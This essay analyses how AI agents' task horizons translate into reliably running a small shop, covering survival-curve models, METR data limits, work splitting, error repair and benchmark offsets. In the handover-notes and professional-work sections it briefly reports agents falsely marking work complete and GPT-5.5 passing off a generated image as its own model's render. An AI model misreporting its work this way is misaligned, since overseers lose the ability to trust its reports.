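All these figures also depend on how reliably agents complete trivial tasks. Agents occasionally fail them, and research on human reliability suggests that people do so about once in 100 to 200 attempts. METR therefore tried capping the success rate in its curve at 99.5%. With that cap and the typical slope, the horizon needed for 99% success over a month rises from 34,000 hours to about 75,000, while with a 99% cap no horizon would be long enough.

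### Why a falling hazard rate helps on long tasks and hurts at high reliability

Under the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, the agent is more than 500 times as likely to last the month as under the half-life model, but it needs a horizon 17 times as long to reach 99% reliability. Both results follow from the two curves sharing a 50% point.

If an agent with a twelve-hour horizon attempts 100 long tasks, 50 will have failed by the twelve-hour mark under both models. Under the half-life model, the hazard rate is constant, so the failures are spread fairly evenly and only about six occur in the first hour. Under the Weibull model with k at 0.6, about 14 occur in the first hour, and the hazard rate falls over time. Of the 50 attempts that survive the first twelve hours, 25 fail in the next twelve under the half-life model, but only 15 do under the Weibull model. This difference compounds, so the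 chance of lasting 167 hours without failure is 0.006% under the half-life model and 3.5% under the Weibull model.

An owner who demands 99% reliability needs to know how long an agent can work before one attempt in 100 has failed. That time is very short if failures are concentrated at the start. For the agent in the example, it is ten minutes under the half-life model and 37 seconds under the Weibull model with k at 0.6. For the agent to be 99% reliable over a month under the Weibull model, its horizon would have to grow enough to lengthen that time from 37 seconds to a month.

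Whether a lower k is better therefore depends on the task. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k is more likely to complete a task much longer than that horizon, such as a month-long project that the owner can try ten times and needs to succeed only once. For routine work that is shorter than the horizon and must not fail, the agent with the higher k is the better choice.

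### Why the data cannot settle the tails

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves using a standard score that penalizes extra complexity. Each curve scored better for seven models, and the log-logistic did slightly better in a more elaborate version of the analysis. The two also performed about equally well in METR's test on held-out tasks.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well because they nearly coincide over the range of measured tasks. If the 50% horizon is twelve hours, the Weibull curve at k = 0.6 predicts 63% success on a six-hour task and the typical log-logistic curve predicts 65%. Both predict 35% on a 24-hour task. But according to Ord, the fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curves do. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and calls 99% horizons "deeply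 uncertain". Kwa and colleagues had already concluded that their data were too limited to measure even 95% horizons with confidence.

More data on short tasks could in principle distinguish the curves, since they imply different failure rates on easy tasks. But Hamilton estimates that telling apart failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of each other, and METR's suite has 228. The suite's shortest tasks are also single-step questions, while its longest are projects, so failures on the two may have different causes.

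Errors in the recorded task lengths also make horizon estimates less accurate. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled as ten minutes long therefore take much longer, and an agent that fails them appears unreliable at short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. METR thinks correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

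Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Users care about the chance of completing a randomly chosen task, which is lower than the chance of completing one of average difficulty because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy tasks raise it. Using the chance for a random task, he estimated that 80% horizons are roughly a tenth of METR's values.

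Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already pools easy and hard tasks, so it should come close to the random-task version without further correction. Moss withdrew his claim that METR had measured only tasks of average difficulty. Barry's model, which separated tasks whose human times were measured from tasks whose times were guessed, had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Two careful analyses of much the same data therefore give horizons that differ more than tenfold, even at a success rate far below 99%.

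A work month is two and a half doublings longer than the longest task in the suite. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen see no reason in advance to expect the steady relation between human time and difficulty to continue on longer tasks. The curve could flatten, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or steepen.

Extrapolating the human curve gives implausible results, which is a reason to distrust the agents' curves at the extremes too. Combining a k of 0.37 with the hour and a half at which METR's professionals succeeded half the time gives people a 2% chance of completing a month-long task and a 99% horizon of about six hundredths of a second. Yet employees complete month-long projects all the time, and nobody fails at 1% of everything that takes a tenth of a second. The hired professionals lacked context and could give up, so their results are a poor guide to how employees do on month-long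 projects. The curve was also fitted to tasks of minutes and hours, so it is poor evidence about much shorter or longer ones.

### Differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard rate

METR's data do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a job, although a k below 1 could be read that way. METR scores each run only as a pass or a fail at the end of the task, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks and does not track how the risk of failure changes during a single task.

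A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The average success rate is 85% on one-hour tasks and 48% on ten-hour tasks, but only falls to 44% on 20-hour tasks. The agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at ten hours, so nearly all its successes from then on come from the easy ones. Someone who fitted a single curve to these averages would wrongly conclude that the hazard rate drops steeply after the first few hours. The electronic parts show the same pattern, because the defective ones break first and leave the sound ones behind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

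Zhao proved that the problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can result from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from a different mixture of tasks whose hazard rates rise. The average curve sets only a lower limit on k within a task, however precisely we measure it.

If failure were a matter of luck at each step, repeated runs of the same task would often have different outcomes. According to Nguyen and Fithian, in 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curve were right.

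Zhao used this agreement to estimate k within a task. Under a constant hazard rate, completing the same one-hour task twice is as hard as completing one two-hour task, so the success curve for pairs of runs should be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If pairs succeed more often than that, the shift is smaller and k is above 1. For Opus 4.6, the shift was 0.53 doublings (95% interval 0.29 to 0.93), which corresponds to a k of about 1.9. Of the ten models with 50% horizons over 100 minutes on the current suite, nine had intervals below one doubling. No model's hazard rate clearly fell in any of the main analyses.

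These counts make the case for a rising hazard rate look stronger than it is. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard rate. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To describe what happens within a task, it must also assume that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, k could exceed 1 even if the risk did not change during the work. The argument from pairs is short and easy to check, but the data analysis is new, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants wrote and checked much of the code.

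More direct evidence requires watching agents step by step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, reports that the hazard rate accelerates and that performance collapses in as few as 16 self-directed steps. Its projections are hard to follow, however, because it combines an average reliability of 61% per step with a forecast of 42% success after eight steps, whereas 61% reliability at each of eight steps would give about 2%. Running the same task at several lengths would be more informative than either approach, but METR's suite contains no experiments of this kind.

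Why the curve falls matters more to a business owner than its exact shape. If success depends mainly on whether a particular business suits the agent, the enormous horizons in the table apply to a randomly chosen business, and a business that suits the agent would require a much shorter one. If k is 1.9 within a given business, an agent with an even chance of lasting about 1,600 hours there would be 99% reliable over a month.

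The owner cannot know in advance which kind of business theirs is, but can find out by running a trial. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent that has completed a 20-hour task was almost certainly given an easy one, so it has an 87% chance of completing another 20 hours of the same work. If the half-life model applied equally to all work, the owner would learn nothing from a trial, because an agent that had lasted a month would be as likely to fail the next day as one that had just started.

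## Whether running a business is one long task or many short ones

Running a shop reliably for a month appears to require such a long horizon because the calculation treats the month as a single 167-hour task. If the month consists of hundreds of small jobs instead, the agent needs a horizon only about as long as the longest job.

METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially divided into independent pieces. By this rule, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words for a few facts is not a long task either, because many people could each search a part. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows about the earlier attempts. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa accordingly describes the horizon as an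 amount of serial labour, meaning hours of work that must be done in sequence.

A shop owner can tell whether a job is one long task or many short ones by asking whether 100 temporary workers could finish it in a day. They could answer 100 customers, but they could not find out whether a lower price brings those customers back next month.

The rule determines how long a task is, but not how many failures a business can survive. Claude Opus 4.6's fitted curve implies 82% success on one-hour tasks, so the model would fail about 180 of the 1,000 maths problems. In a shop, 180 botched jobs could require only apologies to customers or could bankrupt the business, depending on how each failure affects the rest of its work.

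### A shop's month, job by job

Consider a small kitchenware shop with a website and a manager who works 167 hours a month. The hours below are illustrative.

| Work | Manager's hours per month | Longest stretch that has to stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers (400 messages) | 33 | 30 minutes |
| Placing and checking orders | 20 | 1 hour |
| Bookkeeping | 22 | 6 hours, to close the month's accounts |
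| Product pages, signs and posts | 30 | 2 hours |
| Deliveries, rotas and other routine | 25 | 1 hour |
| Pricing and choice of products | 12 | Months |
| Supplier relations | 10 | Months |
| Learning from sales | 8 | Months |
| Keeping promises and correcting old mistakes | 7 | Until the promise falls due |

The work in the first five rows adds up to 130 hours, nearly four fifths of the total, and splits easily into short tasks. Even the monthly accounts can be divided into steps of about an hour.

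The other 37 hours are hard to split up because each decision depends on earlier ones. A sensible price for a frying pan depends on what happened after the last discount. A supplier whose late delivery the manager forgave in March may do the shop a favour in April. If the manager promises to hold a blue casserole for a customer until the 20th, someone has to remember the promise until then.

The horizon needed for an even chance of getting through three months depends on how much of this work belongs together.

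| What counts as one task | Length over three months | Doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each small job | 1 hour | None |
| Each continuing concern, such as pricing | 21 to 36 hours | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| All four continuing concerns together | 111 hours | 3.2 |
| All of the manager's work | 501 hours | 5.4 |

The last row makes sense if even routine work informs the strategy, as when the manager learns what to stock by answering complaints and checking deliveries. The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, which is about nine doublings, or three years at four months per doubling.

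The one-hour figure is too low in one respect, because it is based on a manager who already knows the shop. METR's small comparison of contractors with insiders suggests that an hour of the manager's work could be a 5- to 18-hour task for an agent that starts without this knowledge. Dividing the work into shorter tasks also adds reading time. In recordings of 50 attempts by professionals, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

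### The case for splitting

Todd argued in 2025 that agents able to complete tasks that take several weeks could probably handle difficult projects that take several years "with a little oversight". His example is a PhD thesis, which can be split into pieces that take weeks or months. He also asked what skill multi-year tasks require that multi-month tasks don't. If there is no such skill, agents could eventually become reliable enough to keep working indefinitely.

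Businesses already divide their work this way. When a manager goes on holiday or resigns, someone else takes over using the accounts, the contracts and a folder of notes, and most shops survive the change. An agent with a horizon of a few weeks could run a shop for a fortnight, write handover notes and leave the next fortnight to a new copy of itself.

Programmers have tried the same approach with software agents, which need it because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described consistent progress across many context windows as an open problem. AI Engineer (2026) outlines that post's method, in which an initial session turns a request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file and a set of flags that record which features pass their tests.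 Each later session starts by reading the progress file. A shop could likewise keep a list of promises with due dates, a log of price changes and the reasons for them, and a file on every supplier.

Short pieces are also easier to check. The blogger Zvi argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that preparing a small business's taxes, which looks like one long job, consists mostly of common steps that a person or another AI can verify one at a time. He thinks almost all computer work is like this.

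The weak point in Todd's argument is the "little oversight". Someone has to choose the pieces, notice when the plan is out of date and judge whether a finished piece is good enough. In his account a human manager does this, but in unsupervised operation the agent has to do it for as long as the business runs. The case for splitting work into short tasks is therefore more convincing for the shop's 130 routine hours than for the other 37.

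### What gets lost between the pieces

Epoch AI objects to the splitting argument by taking it to an extreme. All work consists of one-second actions, so by that argument an AI that could do every one-second task should be able to run the whole economy. Epoch AI considers this absurd because such small pieces depend on context outside them, and because it is hard to tell which of many small actions caused a good or bad result. For example, an email reply about a job takes minutes to write but depends on whether the recipient wants the job, and a follow-up about a project depends on an earlier conversation. The objection shows that splitting fails for small enough pieces, but not whether it fails for two-week pieces, which contain much more of their own context.

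Notes can record a decision but leave out the reason for it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses long sessions into summaries. After summarizing, it would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't explain why they had made it. In the kitchenware shop, a new agent might drop a supplier who charges 3% more, not knowing that the cheaper one misses every December deadline. Zvi has had the same problem and suggests writing the reason next to the decision, as programmers do in comments. He had not tested this, and it works only if the agent can guess which reasons later agents will need.

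Notes can also be wrong. According to ericfode's summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Anthropic's agents often marked features as complete without testing them fully, and later sessions saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. AI Engineer adds that the team kept its feature list in a structured data format because the models were less likely to overwrite it, although they still could. A false entry does more harm when the reader has no memory to contradict it. If one agent records a refund that it never sent, every later agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way. The bank statement would expose this mistake, but no other record would reveal a promise that an agent made by telephone and failed to write down.

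Some of these faults are specific to certain models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. Anthropic warns that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve.

Late feedback is harder to fix. The effect of a new price may take weeks to appear, and by then the weather, a rival's sale and two other price changes have affected the figures too. If each change of stock takes a month to judge, an agent gets three rounds of feedback in 90 days, however it divides its work. Late feedback also slows training. Patel points out that an agent has to work for two hours on a two-hour task before anyone can see whether it succeeded, and Todd concedes that a good reward signal is much harder to create for long, messy work that needs a lot of context.

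### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is that language models do not improve with practice as employees do. By mid-2025, he had probably spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short, self-contained language jobs, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. A model's suggestions got better when he corrected it, but the improvement did not last beyond the session. A longer task horizon would not obviously help, since the jobs were already short.

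He compares written instructions to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. Each student leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never played the instrument. However good the notes become, no student learns to play from them. By this analogy, a series of new agents running a shop from an ever longer manual would never gain the skill of an experienced shopkeeper.

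Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as easily as a human. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning within a year, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. Anthropic now describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes, which could be an early form of this. Until models can learn on the job, companies have to train skills into them beforehand. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) mentions practice environments for teaching models to use web browsers and Excel. Human workers don't need such environments, and nobody will build one to teach a model the habits of a single shop's suppliers.

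Zvi thinks Patel could have got much further by giving the model curated examples of his edits. He adds that someone teaching a model has advantages that the saxophone teacher in the analogy lacks. For example, they can send in the same student in the same state as often as necessary, with millions of words of reference material. Human employees also take years of expensive training, and few companies have invested anything comparable in teaching an AI one job.

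Two AI researchers reply in Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Ryan Greenblatt doubts that human learning is different in kind, because people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do the same. He grants that AIs are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, but says they are improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. In his scenario *AI 2027*, companies retrain models on workplace data every week and later every day.

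The objection seems weaker for a small shop over a few months than for Patel's editing. Much of what a shopkeeper learns can be written in a sentence, such as that a supplier is late before holidays. If each of the 400 monthly messages totals 300 words with its reply, three months of correspondence comes to 360,000 words, which fits into the largest context windows Zvi mentions. Judging what the neighbourhood will want next spring is closer to playing the saxophone, and Greenblatt's point about examples counts against the agent here, because a small shop produces few of them.

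### Whether a fresh agent starts at the riskiest point

Replacing a running agent with a fresh one may also make failure more likely. If the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next hour, given no failure so far) falls during a task, an agent that has survived the first hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than a fresh agent would be.

Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a month's work, and ten fresh agents could each do a tenth of it. Under the half-life model, the chance that all ten succeed is still 50%. Under the Weibull model, dividing a task among n agents multiplies the exponent in the survival formula by n^(1−k). The chance that all ten succeed is then 18% if k is 0.6, and 92% if k is 1.9, which is Zhao's tentative estimate for Opus 4.6 within a single task.

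The argument therefore requires the risk of failure to decline over the course of a single job. Ord suggested that the fitted curve may fall only because it mixes easy and hard tasks. In that case, a shop that was easy for one agent to run would stay easy for the next. The handover could still cause failures that none of these formulas include.

Checking each piece of work can outweigh the restart penalty. With k at 0.6, each of the ten pieces succeeds 84% of the time. If the agents could recognize every failed piece and redo it once, the chance of completing all ten would rise from 18% to 77%. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but repeated runs of one agent on one task usually end the same way. Some of a shop's work, such as sending emails, also can't be redone the way its accounts can.

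### A model of operation with repair

All the survival curves fitted to METR's data treat a failure as the end of the task, but a shop can survive most mistakes. If the agent quotes the wrong delivery date, it can apologise and correct it. If it pays the year's rent to a fraudster, however, the shop may close.

A simple model separates these cases. Let r be the number of errors a day, q the share of errors that are fatal, and T the number of days. Fatal errors then occur at a rate of rq a day. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting through T days without one is

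S = exp(−rqT)

Suppose an agent makes 5 errors a day and 1 in 1,000 is fatal. The chance of a fatal error is then about 0.5% a day. Over 90 days the agent makes 450 errors, so the expected number of fatal errors, rqT, is 0.45. The chance of survival is about 64% over 90 days and 16% over a year. If every error were fatal, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the first day.

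The formula has the same shape as the half-life model, with fatal errors in place of all failures. Halving either r or q would raise the chance of surviving 90 days from 64% to 80%. But a modest improvement at catching mistakes can change q a great deal. Suppose that 1 error in 50 would eventually put the shop out of business if nobody dealt with it, and that the agent catches 95% of these in time, so that q is 1 in 1,000. Catching 99% would raise the chance of surviving 90 days to 91%, while catching only 80% would lower it to 17%.

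The assumption of a steady rate is optimistic because small losses use up cash that would have covered a later mistake, and a wrong entry in the records can cause the same error every day. If q starts at 1 in 1,000 and rises steadily by that amount every 30 days, 90-day survival falls from 64% to 32%. Even a shop that survives would lose $9,000 if the 450 errors cost $20 each.

### What the task suites measure of r and q

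METR's suite doesn't directly measure how often an agent makes errors or what share of them it repairs, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't record errors repaired along the way. Agents with the same horizon can therefore have very different error rates. Under the half-life model, an agent with a twelve-hour horizon could make one error every 17 hours and never repair it, or make almost six an hour and repair 99% of them. In a shop where payments and messages take effect at once, the second agent could be much more dangerous.

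The tasks also make it unusually easy for an agent to recover from mistakes while it is working. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few tasks penalize a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early. An agent can break its code ten times and fix it each time, and nothing else in the environment changes in the meantime. Mistakes in the final answer are harder to recover from than they would be in a shop, however, because a wrong answer fails outright, while a customer who receives the wrong pan will usually write in and give the shop a chance to replace it.

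The best evidence in METR's paper on how well agents recover from mistakes comes from its review of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early GPT-4 agent kept repeating actions that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32, which suggests that agents became much better at trying something else. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, which were on harder tasks, and both models still did poorly in settings without clear feedback, where a shop's most expensive errors are likely to go unnoticed.

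Longer horizons don't necessarily lower q. Kwa's note warns that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably have more complex failures, each taking more work to fix. In the model, r would then fall but q would rise, so the shop might last no longer than before.

Measuring q, the fraction of errors that are fatal, requires a long period of operation. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 error in 1,000 is fatal, an observer would need to see about 3,000 errors, none of them fatal. At 5 errors a day, this would take 600 days, or about seven 90-day runs. For a business to have a 99% chance of surviving 90 days, q would have to be about 1 in 45,000, and confirming that with the same confidence would take around 300 such runs.

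## How task horizons differ between kinds of work

METR measured its task horizons mostly on software tasks, but managing a shop involves hardly any programming. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon at programming might have a horizon of one hour at bookkeeping, or ten minutes at using a supplier's website. The domain offset, F, is how many times shorter the horizon is in another kind of work than in programming.

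### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure such offsets. It involved almost no new experiments. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI models and for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks covered science questions, maths contests, programming, operating a computer, answering questions about videos, robot manipulation and driving.

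Fitting a horizon normally requires success rates at several task lengths, but most leaderboards publish only an overall success rate. When METR had separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, it fitted both the horizon and the slope of the curve relating success to task length. When it had only the overall rate, it used the average slope from its own task suite, where the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles. It then estimated the horizon that would produce the overall rate.

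Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and an agent passes 20% of them. The agent's log-odds of success are then −1.39. With log-odds falling by 0.6 per doubling of task length, the tasks are 2.3 doublings above the agent's horizon, which is therefore about two minutes.

On METR's own suite, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. Estimates of how long humans take were often much rougher for other benchmarks. For one set of maths problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions, and for programming puzzles he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews.

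| Kind of work | Best 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance system) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR gives the gap for computer use as 40 to 100 times in its summary, about 50 times in its results and about 100 times in its conclusion. It also says computer use is about two years behind, which fits a 50-fold gap if horizons double every four months.

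Driving is the only entry in the table that resembles continuous operation. METR counted an hour on the road as a success if the driver never had to take over, much as an owner might count a month in which nobody had to step in for the agent. Driving was also the slowest to improve. But the data came from volunteers who tracked only Tesla's cars, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead.

On the video benchmarks, models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. That length is a poor measure of ability, because finding a fact in a long video does not take proportionally more steps. METR therefore excluded benchmarks where length was too weakly related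 to difficulty.

### Using a computer through its screen

The 100-fold gap comes from the original OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks. People complete about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, and the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026 and the top system at 90%.

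METR's shortcut treats every task as having the median length. With a correction for human failures, it converts these scores into horizons of about a minute and a half in 2025 and 21 minutes for Fable 5, which implies a doubling time of at most about five months. The 21-minute estimate depends heavily on the borrowed slope because that horizon is eight times as long as the typical task.

Agents still have far to go on longer tasks. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong built OSWorld 2.0 from 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across an inbox and a bank account. Each workflow has about 27 weighted checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that one score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the other gives partial credit by averaging the share of checkpoints passed. Only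 the full-completion score can be compared with METR's pass-or-fail results. A supplier order with only the quantity wrong would earn most of the partial credit but would not count as full completion.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that the best agent when the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The leaderboard on *OSWorld 2.0*, by project partner Snorkel AI, now lists Claude Opus 5 with full completion of 44% in one run and 31% in another at the same effort setting. Anthropic reports 42% for the newer Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* warns that this run used modified tasks and grading. Much of the progress reported elsewhere is in partial scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%.

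METR's shortcut gives horizons of about 75 and 40 minutes for the two Opus 5 runs. The software horizon of the best models was at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and Benjamin Todd later estimated it at 30 to 40 hours. The computer-use horizon would then be roughly 13 to 60 times shorter than the software horizon. The gap may have narrowed since 2025, but these estimates are too rough to confirm it.

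The results by task length also cast doubt on the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% of tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. Its rate then dropped to 5%, and to zero on the longest tasks. A curve with METR's typical slope, fitted to Opus 4.7's overall score, would predict about 35% on a 25-minute task. None of the four models with published breakdowns came near 50% in any band of task lengths, so their horizons lie outside the data. Each band contains only 17 to 25 tasks, and a breakdown for Opus 5 might look different.

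Agents also now fail for different reasons. In a sample of failures from the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, agents mostly click well enough but lose track of the task. In one workflow, a manager posts a budget and a list of approved suppliers in a team chat, adds an exception, and later raises the budget and changes the supplier. An agent that reads the chat only once fills in the purchase order incorrectly, even if every click is accurate. The models spent under 7% of their activity on recovering from or repairing mistakes.

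An agent running a shop may be able to send commands directly to the till or online store instead of clicking through screens. GPT-5.5 already did 78% of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code, files and direct commands. Direct commands would not help the agent notice that the supplier had changed.

### Cybersecurity

Outside METR, the most careful independent measurements are in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts completing over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates of how long the rest take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

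In November 2025, AISI estimated that task horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over a similar period, so horizons for the two kinds of work were growing at nearly the same rate before the newest models.

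AISI's suite, like METR's, is now too easy to measure the strongest models well. It contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it means they understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

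A separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found that task horizons in offensive cybersecurity have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours in that study, with a limit of two million tokens. METR's figure for the same model is twelve hours, which is four times as long. That gap equals two doublings, or eight months at four months each, even though METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks. Some of the gap may come from the token limit, so an offset between two suites can reflect test conditions as well as the kind of work.

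### Paid professional work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to commercial work because it uses 240 finished projects that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected from freelancers on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median of 11.5 hours of human work and $200 per project. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

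When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that reviewers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. The rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the projects they had not evaluated.

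The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. For example, transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but still beyond the agents, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes agents minutes. Fable 5 was no better at short projects than at long ones, so there is no length below which it usually succeeds. It would therefore be meaningless to use METR's shortcut to convert a 15.8% pass rate on 11.5-hour projects into a horizon of about 100 minutes.

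A forecast for this kind of work has to extrapolate the pass rate instead. The odds of acceptance rose sevenfold in eight months, from 1 in 39 to about 1 in 5. At that pace, the pass rate would reach 50% after another seven months and 90% after sixteen. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and some of the increase came from better conditions. The developers raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision.

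Office tasks are more like software tasks. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a 2026 benchmark of tasks in office programs, scores were lower on tasks that took people longer, and they fell faster for AI models than for people. The strongest model scored above 50 on only 14% of the tasks. Because the benchmark awards graded scores, a forecaster would have to decide what score counts as success before deriving a horizon, and a stricter threshold would give a shorter horizon.

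For finance and administration, the available numbers are mostly pass rates. Snorkel AI lists these leading results:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Gathering financial evidence, analysis and compliance | 25.1% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions from incomplete evidence | 30.5% |
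| WorkplaceAgents | Professional documents and other deliverables | 21.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Long professional workflows in many industries | 46.9% |

The last of these has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. Programs and AI judges compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). AI judges can be too generous. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a generated picture as if it were a view of its crude 3D model of a bathroom.

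Converting a pass rate into a horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take. Assuming METR's typical slope, a 25% pass rate would imply a horizon of under ten minutes if the tasks take half an hour, and over two hours if they take eight hours. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that agents can replace a profession.

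### How an offset changes the date

If horizons in two kinds of work double at the same rate, the shorter one reaches any given length later by

delay = log2(F) × D

where D is the doubling time. The formula follows from the definition of the offset. A domain with a horizon F times shorter needs log2(F) extra doublings, and each takes D months. Seven months, used below as the slow case, is the long-run value in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

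| Offset | Extra doublings | Delay if D is 4 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

Because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the offset, even a large offset doesn't rule out a forecast. Differences in growth rates matter more. If L is the task length of interest, Dd is the doubling time in the other domain, and H0 is still the software horizon at the start, the wait is Dd × log2(F × L/H0). The next table starts from Opus 4.6's twelve-hour software horizon in February 2026 and gives the number of months until the 50% horizon in the other domain reaches one work month.

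| Doubling time in the domain | F = 1 | F = 10 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 4 months | 15 | 28 | 42 |
| 7 months | 27 | 50 | 73 |
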